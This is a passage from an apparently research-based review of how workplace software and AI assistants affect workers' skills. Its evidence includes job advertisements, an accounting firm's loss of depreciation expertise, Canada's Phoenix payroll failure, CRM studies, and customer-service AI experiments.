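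The supply of workers probably matters too, since firms may design jobs around the people they can hire. The drop from 2.8 points to 1 suggests that American employers could ask for more education partly because more Americans had it. In Chile, the shift away from skilled workers appeared in industries where fewer than half of the workforce had a college education. In the better-educated industries, the estimate was in the opposite direction but not statistically significant.

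But I think the biggest reason the two studies differ is that they measure different outcomes, so both can be right about the same firm.

Dillender and Forsythe studied what employers require of new hires in a given job, while Almeida and colleagues studied how a firm's staff divides among broad groups of workers. Suppose a wholesaler installs a system that decides when to reorder stock. It may want more experience from its next accounts clerk, and it may also hire ten more warehouse workers because sales have grown. The first method would record upskilling, and the second would record a shift towards unskilled work. The studies still conflict on the number of administrative jobs, which fell in the American estimates and seems to have risen in Chile, perhaps because the Chilean firms that adopted the software were growing.

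### Which part of the job the software takes

Even within one country, similar software has had opposite effects on similar jobs. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over a lot of routine work in both jobs, such as recording transactions in the first and computing prices in the second, but the jobs changed in different directions.

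| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute this to the tasks that remained after computerisation. Computers took over basic bookkeeping, which was the easy part of an accounting clerk's job, and the remaining work included solving problems that required specialised knowledge. For inventory clerks, computers took over the hard part, checking stock against specifications and working out prices, which left mostly counting, weighing and shelving. More people could do that work, so more people entered the job and pay fell.

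Their model ranks tasks by the expertise they need, on a scale from 0 to 1. A worker can do every task up to their own level and none above it, and must be able to do every task in the job that software does not do. Every job also includes some generic tasks that anyone can do. Software takes over the tasks that need the least expertise first. Suppose the hardest task is at 0.7 in one job and 0.3 in another. When software reaches 0.5, workers in the first job still need their expertise and have become more productive, because software does their easier tasks. The second job has only generic tasks left. If software later reaches 0.7, the first job will also have only generic tasks left. In this model, the accounting clerk's advantage lasts only until software can do the hardest part of the job.

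Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations, using official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They treated a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a field. Relative to other occupations, those that lost their less expert tasks tended to rise in pay and employ fewer people, while those that lost their more expert tasks tended to fall in pay and employ more. Rare words are an indirect measure of skill, but Autor and Thompson found that they predict an occupation's pay. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), they apply the same lesson to AI, arguing that it matters which tasks a technology automates as well as how many.

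Autor and Thompson's explanation of why there are fewer accounting clerks is less convincing. They argue that fewer people qualify when a job demands more expertise. But if a clerk always had to be able to do the hardest task, removing the easy ones doesn't disqualify anybody. The skill requirement rises only if employers also add harder tasks, as they did in the American advertisements. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that firms needed fewer clerks once each clerk could do more. Average pay may also have risen partly because firms mostly cut their lowest-paid clerks, which would raise the average even if nobody got a raise.

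The model also assumes that the remaining tasks stay together in one job. Braverman would expect an employer to separate them and give the easier ones to lower-paid workers. Autor and Thompson suggest that tasks stay together when handing one over would be awkward, as with expense claims, since only the traveller knows the reason for each cost. But their model takes each job's set of tasks as given, so it can't predict what happens when a manager splits up a job.

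### One technology on two floors of a bank

*Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) describes managers making that decision at a large American bank that began to work from digital images of cheques instead of the paper cheques.

Downstairs, the deposit-processing department recorded the amounts on the cheques. Software could now read many of the amounts from the images, so it replaced some of the clerks who had typed them in. The remaining jobs became more specialised, with some clerks typing only the amounts the software could not read. This is close to what Braverman saw when banks introduced encoding machines.

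Upstairs, another department handled exceptions, such as cheques that would overdraw an account or that a customer had asked the bank to stop. Each clerk had specialised in one type. Managers reorganised the department so that a single clerk dealt with all the exceptions on a customer's account. This was easier once several people could look at the same cheque on a screen. The clerks now needed to know more, because they had to understand every type of exception and how one might affect another.

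Managers downstairs had less choice, because typing amounts leaves little to build a better job from, whereas deciding what to do about an overdraft takes some judgement. But the images did not force the managers upstairs to combine the jobs. They could have kept one clerk for overdrafts and another for stopped cheques. This supports Zuboff's view that managers have real choices, at least where the software leaves some judgement to people. However, one bank can't show how often managers choose as these ones did.

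### What an advertisement can't show

Advertisements are good evidence about job deskilling because they record what an employer asks of a new hire. They are weaker evidence of what the work requires, since an employer may ask for a degree that the job doesn't need, just as employers asked Braverman's keypunch operators for a diploma. Advertisements also don't show how a clerk spends the day. An online advertisement has no space limit, as Dillender and Forsythe point out, so an employer can keep listing a task that hardly anyone still does.

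The sample also leans towards firms that are growing or that lose staff quickly, because they advertise most often. A firm whose clerks stay for twenty years hardly appears. Some employers leave out software they expect every applicant to know or plan to teach. Dillender and Forsythe think this is the more common error, so their figures probably understate how much software people use.

The most important gap is that job advertisements don't measure the skills of people who already have the job. Suppose an accounts clerk joined a firm in 2005, when she had to reconcile supplier statements by hand, and the firm then installed software that does it for her. When her colleague retires in 2015, the firm advertises for someone with three years' experience who knows Excel and can help with budgets. Judging by the advertisement, the job now requires more skill. Meanwhile, the clerk may have forgotten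 how to reconcile a statement and may never have learned to budget, but the advertisement would be the same if she had kept all her skills.

Evidence on workers already exposed to new technology is less encouraging than the evidence from job advertisements. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) matched the text of patents to descriptions of job tasks and used American administrative records to follow workers' earnings. Exposure to labour-saving technology reduced earnings for both white-collar and blue-collar workers, across age groups. Lower earnings don't show that anyone lost an ability, since a clerk may do the old task as well as ever after employers stop paying for it. Still, technology can leave existing workers worse off even as employers ask more of new recruits.

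Employers in the American advertisements may have asked for the extra six weeks of experience because the work is harder. A less hopeful explanation is that software now does the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn, so firms would rather hire people who learned elsewhere. If many firms did this, the requirement would keep rising while fewer people had the chance to meet it, which would be a sign of missed skill formation. Advertisements alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

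## What happens to expertise when software takes over the work?

Employers hardly ever take software away to see whether their staff can still do the work. An accounting firm in Northern Europe ran this test by accident in 2015, when its managers replaced a specialised program with a general one. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues began interviewing the firm's accountants in late 2016 for a study of automation in general. They changed the study's focus when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task the old program had done for them. The study draws on 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at the firm, two at the company that made the program, and one at the national association of accounting firms.

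### Seven years of automatic depreciation

The firm, which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps other companies' books. The task was fixed-asset accounting, which means recording how a client's buildings, vehicles and machines lose value as they age. The work is hard because company accounts and tax returns follow different rules.

Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts spread the cost over ten years, at €10,000 a year. The tax rules let it deduct a quarter of the remaining value each year, which is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years, the client has deducted €23,750 more for tax than its accounts show. Someone has to record that difference every year for every asset. If nobody does, the mismatch grows, and whoever finds it later will have trouble tracing its source.

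The law gives little practical guidance on this, so accountants learn mostly by working through cases. Until 2008, those at AccComp did much of the work by hand. Then the firm bought a program that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call FAMSyst. Once an accountant had entered the price of each asset and chosen a depreciation method, FAMSyst calculated the depreciation for both purposes, recorded the difference, and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. When the law changed, the vendor updated the program.

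AccComp took some precautions. It made one accountant the "key user", who went to outside training and then taught the others. Accountants could also press F1 in FAMSyst to see how the program had handled an item. But the firm encouraged the other accountants to attend outside training without requiring it, and nobody assessed what they knew. The accountants rarely used the explanation function, because the figures were always right.

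In 2015, senior managers decided to run everything on one central system and retired FAMSyst. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to calculate depreciation in Excel again. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise.

The loss of knowledge had already affected the choice of the new system. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the case, reports that the accountants told managers which features they wanted but couldn't list everything FAMSyst did. One of them remembered talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm had decided to do without, which turned out to be the function that recorded the differences between accounts and tax.

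After the switch, nobody recorded those differences. Some of the accountants had not known that FAMSyst did it, or that anyone needed to. Eventually, the tax office and clients began asking why the balance sheets did not match. AccComp's own staff had once had the knowledge to explain this, but the firm now had to pay consultants from FAMSyst's vendor, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

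The accountants asked for the automatic functions back, but their managers thought the accountants should have the knowledge themselves. So the accountants studied the tax rules and FAMSyst's manual. They could still open old client files in an offline version of the program, and they worked backwards from its figures to learn how it had calculated them. AccComp ran workshops on example cases, had the accountants write their own manuals, and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, their skills were clearly improving. The loss was therefore at least partly reversible, but recovery was still under way about two years after the switch. Recovery also depended on old calculations that another vendor might not have left available.

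### Two ways to make a tedious task easier

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a causal loop diagram, which shows how a change in one thing increases or reduces another. They build on a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". Someone who is always tired can sleep better and exercise, which works slowly, or drink coffee, which works at once. The coffee makes sleeping better feel less urgent, so the person comes to need more coffee.

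Accountants at AccComp could make fixed-asset accounting less burdensome in two ways. They could become more skilled by doing the task attentively, which takes a long time, or they could hand it to FAMSyst, which made it easier immediately. In principle they could do both, because an accountant can let a program do the calculations and still follow them closely.

The accountants at AccComp lost expertise because they became complacent. They had seldom seen FAMSyst fail, so they stopped worrying and paid less attention to what it did. They forgot some of what they knew and did not learn the new rules. The manual task then became harder for them, which gave them another reason to rely on FAMSyst.

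Managers went through something similar. FAMSyst freed the accountants for other work, so the firm got more done with the same staff. The managers saw this benefit and no drawback, and had no business reason to insist on training. Because nobody insisted on it, the accountants paid even less attention.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues divide attentive work into three activities, all of which lapsed.

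| Activity | What FAMSyst did | What the accountants stopped doing |
|---|---|---|
| Following the process | Calculated depreciation and recorded the differences | Thinking about the steps, or looking them up with F1 |
| Keeping knowledge current | Applied each change in the law through an update | Learning the changes; one often tuned out during internal training |
| Checking the output | Produced a finished report and answers to likely questions | Examining reports before filing them; one pasted the answers straight into replies to the tax office |

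The accountants remained legally responsible for these reports and kept their formal duties and their authority to correct figures, but they became less able to tell whether a figure was wrong. Legal responsibility alone evidently did not keep them checking.

The least convincing part of the diagram shows falling skill making the task more burdensome, which then increases reliance on the software. While FAMSyst was running, the accountants did not feel this extra burden because they were not doing the task, and they could not have relied on FAMSyst much more than they already did. The loop therefore better explains why it was so hard to go back than why the accountants' attention faded, which the program's success is enough to explain.

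### Why good software hid the loss

A less reliable program would have kept the accountants in practice. Suppose an accountant files 500 reports a year and spends 20 minutes checking each one, or about 167 hours a year. If 5 per cent of the reports contain an error, she finds 25 errors a year and has to work out what went wrong each time. If only 0.1 per cent do, she finds one error every two years, after more than 330 hours of checking. Most people would understandably stop checking long before then.

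AccComp also lost a source of outside feedback. Before FAMSyst, the tax office often queried the firm's reports, and the accountants had to explain their figures. With FAMSyst, errors and unclear items largely disappeared, and so did most of these queries. The accountants took this as a sign that all was well. It was good evidence that the reports were sound, but not that anyone at the firm could still have produced them without the software.

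The loss of expertise stayed hidden for so long because a correct report looks the same whether the accountant who files it understands every line or none. FAMSyst's sales manager told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that someone with quite limited knowledge of fixed assets could use the software. A manager who judged staff by their output would have seen only improvement from 2008 to 2015.

The explanation function may even have made things worse. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the accountants felt reassured that they could look up the program's reasoning whenever they needed to, which made it easier to rely on the program without reading that reasoning.

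For seven years, the accountants' loss of skill did AccComp no visible harm, and it might never have mattered if managers had kept FAMSyst, so the case doesn't show that the firm should have bought worse software. The accounting manager told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that thin profit margins in outsourced accounting made automation the right choice. But he also thought that having to understand the work again was useful in case a program ever calculated something wrong. AccComp's accountants would have struggled to notice such an error while they relied on FAMSyst, though as far as anyone knows it never made one.

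### How much one firm can show

The case is unusually detailed, but only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody tested their skills before, during or after their use of FAMSyst. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues inferred the loss from what the accountants said and from the missing entries.

The interviews also took place after the trouble had begun, and memories of the preceding decade were not exact. The 2018 account dates AccComp's use of the program from about 2005, while the 2023 paper dates it from 2008. In the later paper, the mismatches emerged some months after the switch, but an accountant quoted in the earlier one remembered it taking a year. These differences don't change the story much, but they are a reason not to rely on the timing. The accountants also wanted FAMSyst back, which may have influenced how hard they said the manual work was.

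Some of the apparent skill erosion had other causes. One accountant had never done fixed-asset accounting by hand before she used the program, so she had not developed the skill to begin with. Poor planning of the switch was also part of the problem. Even a highly skilled accountant can overlook an entry that a program has been making silently if nobody has written down what the program does. A list of FAMSyst's functions, drawn up before the switch, might have prevented the missing entries without restoring anyone's skill, but it would not have helped the accountants work out what the entries should be.

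Rinta-Kahila and colleagues later showed their diagram to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who recognised the problem and found the explanation plausible. The responses suggest that the problem is not unique to AccComp, but they don't test the diagram, because the researchers did not measure complacency or skill at either company.

### Auditors without their software

Researchers have come closer to measuring skill in auditing, where accountants check other companies' books. Large audit firms use software that guides staff through an audit. In *Audit support systems and decision aids*, Dowling and Leech (2007) studied the systems of five international firms and developed a way to describe how restrictive each was. A restrictive system takes the auditor through fixed steps, while a looser one gives the auditor more choice of method. *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed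 to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) lists reasons firms have to prefer restrictive systems, including efficiency, enforcement of the firm's own method, and consistent documents to show to regulators.

In *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) asked auditors at three major international firms to list, without their usual software, the main business risks common to clients in an industry they knew. Auditors whose firms' software normally gave little support listed more of the relevant risks.

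This test measured what people knew without the software, which was never tested at AccComp. But the auditors had not been randomly assigned to their firms, and a firm that buys less restrictive software may also hire or train people differently. The test also covered only declarative knowledge, and only once, so if the auditors with restrictive software knew less, it can't show whether they had forgotten the risks or never learned them.

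*An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) describes an experiment on learning by McCall and colleagues. One group of management accountants learned with a computer system that made information easy to find, while another group searched printed materials. The computer group did better on projects during the learning period. Several weeks later, both groups took a test without any materials, and the computer group remembered less and performed worse. An employer who looked only at the projects would have wrongly concluded that the computer group had learned more.

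Restrictive software can also impair work while people are using it. In a study by Seow that Sutton and colleagues summarise, people looked for weaknesses in a company's internal controls, the procedures that guard against error and fraud. One version of the software made them respond to every control on a list. The other showed a similar list but let them record strengths and weaknesses freely. People using the restrictive version were more likely to miss weaknesses that the list did not mention. They had stopped looking beyond the list but had not lost any skill, since a single task is too short for that.

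Junior auditors can be poor judges of how much they know. Dowling and Leech (2014), in *A big 4 firm's use of information technology to control the audit*, studied how auditors at one of the four largest firms reacted to a new system. According to Sutton and colleagues, junior staff thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because they could complete tasks so easily, while more experienced auditors doubted that the juniors could manage without the system. Those doubts are weak evidence, because older staff in most professions have similar doubts about younger staff. But in a later study by Stensjö, junior auditors admitted that they did not really understand the automated tasks they were completing.

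### The theory of technology dominance

In 1998, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance, which ties these results together. It concerns professionals who use software that gives expert advice. Sutton and colleagues set out its eight propositions, which cover when people rely on such software, how it affects their decisions, and what it does to expertise over time.

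Four of the propositions are about reliance on the software. Among people with little or moderate experience, those with less experience rely on it more. Experienced people rely on it more when the task is complex, when they know the software well, and when it approaches the problem as they would expect an expert to.

The theory's next two propositions cover novices and experts separately. A novice who uses expert software may make worse decisions, because the novice has to gather and interpret the information it needs and can't tell whether its advice is reasonable. An expert can handle the information and judge the advice, and so should make better decisions with the software than without it. Arnold and colleagues tested this with insolvency professionals, who deal with failing companies. The software increased bias in the novices' decisions, while the experts used its advice to correct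 biases they would normally have had.

The last two propositions are that, over the long run, continued use of the software erodes its users' skills and widespread use slows the growth of knowledge in the whole profession. Together with the earlier propositions, they suggest that an expert who lets the software decide for long enough may come to resemble a novice, and so lose the ability that made it safe to rely on the software.

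Most of the evidence concerns novices who failed to learn, and much less concerns experts who lost a skill. Sutton and colleagues rely mainly on the AccComp case for the loss of skill among experienced people, so their review and the case study aren't independent evidence. The proposition about whole professions is nearly untestable at present, and Sutton and colleagues themselves ask how anyone would know that a field's knowledge had stagnated.

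They also write that deskilling "invariably occurs" with prolonged use of such software, which goes well beyond the evidence. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite a study by Sayed that found no deskilling from an ERP system, and work by Orellana that found people can make up for knowing less about a task by knowing more about the software. Differences in what the software does may partly explain the mixed findings. An ERP system that stores and passes on records leaves more of the thinking to its users than a program that fills in their tax forms does.

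Some of the disagreement may also come from when researchers measure. Orellana's finding is about how well people perform with the software, and AccComp's accountants performed very well with FAMSyst. Knowledge of the program was a good substitute for knowledge of depreciation until the program was gone. A study that ended in 2014 could have reported successful reskilling at AccComp.

The experiments with experts are a stronger objection to the idea that software always weakens judgement. But they measured decisions over a short period, while the experts still had all the expertise they started with. The software was also designed to work with an expert by exchanging information and explaining its advice. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that newer results for experts are more questionable, and attribute this to software that does not collaborate in this way. They may be right, but their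 explanation makes the proposition hard to refute, since anyone can blame a disappointing result on software that was not collaborative enough.

### Removing the experts before the software works

An organisation can also lose expertise even if its employees forget nothing, as Canada's federal government did when it replaced its payroll system. In 2009, it set out to change how it paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. It planned to replace a 40-year-old system with software called Phoenix and to move the payroll work of 46 departments to a single Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

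Pay advisors did this work, processing changes in pay, advising employees and correcting errors. The 46 departments eliminated about 1,200 pay advisor positions, and the Pay Centre replaced them with 460. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes this cut as the main source of the $70 million a year that the government expected to save.

The government assumed that the advisors would become far more productive. Each had handled 184 employees' files on average, and the government expected this to rise to 200 after the move to Miramichi and 400 once Phoenix was running. But many experienced advisors did not move, so many of those at the Pay Centre were new to the job. By July 2015, the advisors there could handle only about 150 files each.

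The shortfall existed seven months before Phoenix went live, so the new software can't have been the cause. The Auditor General attributed it largely to a lack of training and experience. At 150 files each, 460 advisors could handle 69,000 employees' files, but the Pay Centre already had 92,000. The executives in charge of Phoenix nevertheless sent it another 92,000. To handle all 184,000 at that rate, the Pay Centre would have needed about 1,227 advisors, slightly more than the number of positions the government had eliminated.

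The same arithmetic casts doubt on how much productivity fell. If 1,200 positions had served those 184,000 employees, each would have covered about 153, almost exactly what the newcomers in Miramichi managed. The Auditor General's average of 184 could still be right if many of the positions were vacant. But the evidence that the plan was unrealistic is stronger than the evidence that inexperience made the advisors much slower.

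The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) counted the pay requests waiting at the Pay Centre, including ordinary changes and corrections of errors.

| End of month | Requests waiting | Employees waiting | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 41,774 | 15,480 | Pay Centre has finished hiring |
| January 2016 | 95,589 | 35,912 | Phoenix not yet in use |
| April 2016 | 206,223 | 72,182 | Phoenix in use in all departments |
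| June 2017 | 494,534 | 152,517 | End of the audit period |

The backlog more than doubled in the year before Phoenix, while the old system was still running. Part of that growth came from departments transferring their existing requests to Miramichi, so not all of it reflects slower work. The backlog grew by about 54,000 requests in the year before January 2016 and by almost 400,000 in the seventeen months after.

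Pay errors also became more common. In April 2016, about 30 per cent of employees in the Auditor General's sample had an error in their pay, and a year later 51 per cent did. By June 2017, the government owed 51,000 employees a total of $228 million, and another 59,000 employees owed it $295 million.

### Lost expertise, faulty software or poor management?

Phoenix had serious faults, so inexperienced staff did not cause most of this on their own. One fault concerned acting pay, the extra money an employee earns while standing in for a superior. If a clerk stands in for her manager for six weeks and the paperwork arrives a month late, someone has to work out what she should have earned in each pay period and pay her the difference. Phoenix could not do this automatically when it went live, even though departments sent in many requests late. About a quarter of the waiting requests involved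 acting pay. The government added the function in March 2017, but 40 per cent of these requests still needed some work by hand.

Phoenix could not automatically apply the complicated shift rules for nurses, prison officers and coastguard crews. Entering certain data during a pay calculation caused errors, so advisors could not use parts of the system for about five of every ten working days, however experienced they were.

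Many of these faults followed from management decisions. In 2012, IBM, which was building Phoenix, estimated that it would cost $274 million, but the approved budget was $155 million. The executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive pay, instead of asking for more money. The Auditor General checked 111 of the 984 functions that the department had planned to include at launch and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed testing, and nobody had retested them. The executives also cancelled a trial run in one department, because the system had major defects and rescheduling the trial would have delayed the launch. Consultants advised starting with a few departments and keeping the old system running alongside Phoenix, but the executives went ahead without considering that advice.

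Lost expertise still mattered. Phoenix handled fewer cases automatically than planned, so advisors had to settle more of them by hand, and that work needed experience. New advisors had to learn more than 80,000 federal pay rules while also learning a faulty system, from training that the Auditor General found generic and incomplete. In a survey, advisors said that Phoenix often rejected their entries and that they often did not know why.

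The government also made poor use of the experts it still had. The department in charge did not draw on other departments' long experience with complex pay requests when it designed Phoenix, and it never completed the final testing by pay advisors. Experienced advisors might have pointed out early that a payroll system without retroactive pay would not work in an organisation that did so much of its paperwork late, though the executives might not have listened, given how they treated other warnings.

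The Canadian government lost expertise in a different way from AccComp. The advisors who stayed behind when the work moved to Miramichi may have remembered everything they knew about federal pay, but the Pay Centre could no longer draw on it. AccComp still had its accountants, but they had lost the knowledge. AccComp's software also worked well for seven years, whereas the Canadian government gave up its experienced staff because it was counting on software that did not yet exist.

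Fifty-five departments kept their own advisors, about 800 people, and used the same faulty software as the rest. If their backlogs had been much smaller, lost expertise would be the most likely reason for the difference. The Auditor General could not make this comparison because there were no complete figures on these departments' backlogs. Paycheque errors did rise across all departments, and the two departments with their own advisors that the auditors examined closely both had significant trouble getting accurate information into Phoenix on time. So keeping the experienced staff would not have made the project succeed, though it would probably have left the government with more people able to correct its mistakes.

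## What did CRM systems do to sales and service work?

An experienced salesperson's knowledge is largely about particular customers, and a CRM system stores some of it where colleagues can read it. Researchers have seldom measured how this affects anyone's skill. *Sales force automation* (Buttle, Ang and Iriana, 2006) reviewed studies of software for salespeople and found that academics had tried to answer only four questions, none of them directly about skill: why organisations adopt the software, how it affects them, why projects succeed or fail, and why some salespeople use it more than others.

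Individual studies have the same gap. Jelinek, Ahearne and colleagues (2006) surveyed 156 salespeople at a manufacturing firm before their software arrived and again six months later, to see who adopted it and how that affected sales. *The dark side of sales technologies* links the stress of a new CRM system to lower job satisfaction. In *High Touch Through High Tech*, Ahearne and colleagues (2008) came closer to studying skill by including knowledge in their model of how technology helps pharmaceutical salespeople. But they treated knowledge as one way software might raise sales, not as something it might erode, and they emphasised improvements in customer service and adaptability.

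Sales figures can't show whether CRM systems deskilled salespeople, because a salesperson who remembers that a customer renews in March may sell the same amount as one who reads it on a screen.

### Salespeople who changed their minds

Speier and Venkatesh (2002), in *The Hidden Minefields in the Adoption of Sales Force Automation Technologies*, surveyed 454 salespeople at two firms that had introduced such software. Just after training, the salespeople viewed it favorably. Six months later, most of them had rejected it. Absenteeism and resignations had risen, and the salespeople were less satisfied, less committed to their employer and less likely to feel that the job suited them. Those most committed to selling as a profession became more negative about their jobs as they gained experience with the software.

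Speier and Venkatesh explain this with identity theory, the idea that people see themselves partly through their roles and resist what conflicts with those roles. A salesperson who takes pride in judging when to call a customer may well dislike software that suggests when to call and shows a manager whether they did. Their complaint concerns discretion and professional standing rather than lost ability.

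Both firms had introduced the software, so there was no comparison group without it, and some of the resignations may have had other causes. Enthusiasm was also first measured just after a training course, when it was probably high, which may exaggerate the later decline. Still, the same thing happened at both firms, and a bad year for sales would not easily explain the finding about professional commitment.

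By contrast, the government agency's staff avoided their ERP system at first and later used it in their own way. Salespeople can probably refuse a CRM system more easily, because they can still close deals from memory, while a clerk can't pay a supplier outside the ERP system. Refusing keeps the salesperson in practice but leaves the firm's customer records incomplete. If the salesperson then resigns, the firm loses the knowledge it bought the software to keep.

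### One customer record, two effects

Suppose a seller of medical supplies knows that a hospital's buyer places large orders in June, because any unspent budget lapses at the end of the month. She also knows that he always refuses the first price. She types both facts into the CRM system. The following June she is on leave, and a trainee reads her notes, calls the buyer and offers a price with room to come down.

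The seller still knows everything she knew before, but her employer could now fill her job with someone on lower pay, which is job deskilling. The trainee has made a sale that would otherwise have required years of getting to know the customer. If he asks himself why the buyer orders in June, he may think to ask other hospitals about their budgets, but if he only follows the note, he won't know how to sell to a customer who has no notes.

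Written notes make trainees more productive at once, but may not make them more skilled. Ko and Dennis (2011), in *Profiting from Knowledge Management*, followed 2,154 sales representatives at a pharmaceutical firm for 24 months as they used a database of written-down know-how. Those who used it performed better, and the benefit grew over time and varied with their experience. The benefit could equally have grown because the representatives were learning the trade or because they were getting better at searching the database, and their sales would look the same either way.

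### What an AI assistant added to scripts and records

Customer-service staff have worked with both scripts and customer records for years. At Taobao, the Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, staff who answer customers by chat have a panel showing each customer's orders and past contacts, and a searchable library of standard replies and procedures. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested what an AI assistant adds to these tools. (Call-centre workers are usually called agents, but "staff" avoids confusion with AI agents.)

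The experiment covered 5,940 people who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. They could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9 per cent, or about three seconds, and the length of the whole chat by 1.1 per cent, or about five seconds. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But customers were as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38 per cent of chats. Ni and colleagues note that Alibaba's procedures still limited what staff could offer. Staff with the assistant could reach a permitted solution sooner, but they still could not offer a better one.

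The effect varied widely with staff's earlier ratings. Access raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points among the fifth of staff who had been rated lowest. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers came back. Staff handled several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant seem to have spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly. Their lower ratings therefore look like a result of divided attention. Four weeks is very little time to lose a skill, and Ni and colleagues leave long-run deskilling as an open question.

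The estimated gain for the lowest-rated staff may also be too large. People selected for an unusually bad month tend to do better the next month anyway. A comparison with equally low-rated staff who lacked the assistant should account for this. Yet the average rating of the lowest group with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, which is almost exactly the estimated gain. This would mean that equally low-rated staff without the assistant barely improved, which would be surprising. Some of the estimated gain may therefore be an ordinary rebound, and some of the loss among the highest-rated staff may be an ordinary decline after an unusually good month.

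### An assistant trained on the best staff's chats

The better evidence on learning comes from an American company that sells business software to small firms. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 of its technical-support staff, most of them in the Philippines, and about three million of their chats. The work is harder than at Taobao. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, and staff spend most of that time finding out what is wrong.

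The assistant was built on OpenAI's GPT-3, an early language model. Its developer trained it further on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers, who tend, for example, to ask more questions before proposing a solution. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and staff could ignore it. It took the CRM idea a step further because nobody had to write down the experts' knowledge.

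The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Each user first needed a three-hour training session, only two people could teach it, and the budget limited the number of users. On an average team, the share of staff with the assistant rose from 5 per cent in October 2020 to 70 per cent in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare how each person's work changed after they got the assistant with how work changed over the same months for coworkers who didn't have it.

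Staff resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour with the assistant, a gain of about 0.3 over the two an hour they resolved before. Managers chose who went to which training session, and staff who got the assistant were already somewhat more productive than those who never did. A simple comparison therefore overstates the gain, at 24 per cent. The 15 per cent estimate compares each person's output with and without the assistant and adjusts for time in the job. It is still approximate, since other standard methods put the gain between 0.22 and 0.58 problems an hour.

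With the assistant, productivity rose 36 per cent among the least skilled fifth of staff, while the most skilled showed no significant change in productivity and a small fall in quality. People in their first month solved about 0.7 more problems an hour, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Staff who had the assistant from the start went from 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5 in two months, compared with eight to ten months for staff without it.

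Braverman expected employers to use technology to shorten training, and at this company newcomers reached a given level of output in a quarter of the time or less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay or on the skills of new recruits, so it is unknown whether the company went on to hire cheaper people. Newcomers may have learned in two months what used to take eight, or they may have been reading answers off the screen without learning them.

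### What happened during outages

The assistant sometimes stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for instance, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. During these outages, staff had to serve customers without it. If they had been relying on the assistant without learning from it, their chats should have become as slow as before they had it, or slower if their skills had eroded.

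Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the developer's incident reports to find the major outages and compared chats during those outages with chats from before each person had the assistant.

| Chats compared with those before the assistant | Change in length |
|---|---|
| Assistant working | About 10–15% shorter |
| Major outage | About 15–25% shorter |
| Major outage about one month after getting the assistant | Little change |
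| Major outage after three months | Shorter |
| Major outage, staff who had followed the most suggestions at first | Shorter, and soon after getting the assistant |
| Major outage, staff who had followed the fewest | No shorter, even after long access |

The best evidence of learning is that people were faster without the tool after three months than after one. A tool that only supplied answers wouldn't have produced that improvement. The estimates account for time in the job, so ordinary experience shouldn't explain it either. People who tried the suggestions learned more from them, as expected, but they chose to try them and may have been keener to learn.

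The test has several weaknesses, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly acknowledge. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. Taken literally, the estimates imply that people worked faster without the assistant than with it. More likely, the chats during outages differed in some way, or the difference in speed is due to chance. Outages did not always affect everyone, so some staff in these comparisons may still have received suggestions.

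The only outcome measured was chat length, because the company did not record whether each problem was solved. A worker who had picked up the assistant's brisk style might finish sooner without being better at finding the fault. An outage of a few hours is also an easy test, since most workers would not meet a very unusual problem in that time.

Even so, the result is evidence against rapid skill erosion. After several months with the assistant, staff showed no sign of being slower without it than they had been before they started using it. This doesn't contradict the AccComp finding, because AccComp's accountants had used their program for seven years.

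The outage test is much weaker at detecting skills that workers never learned. It compares people with their own chats from before they had the assistant, and newcomers who had it from their first day have no such chats. Those newcomers are the ones who might never have learned to diagnose a fault unaided.

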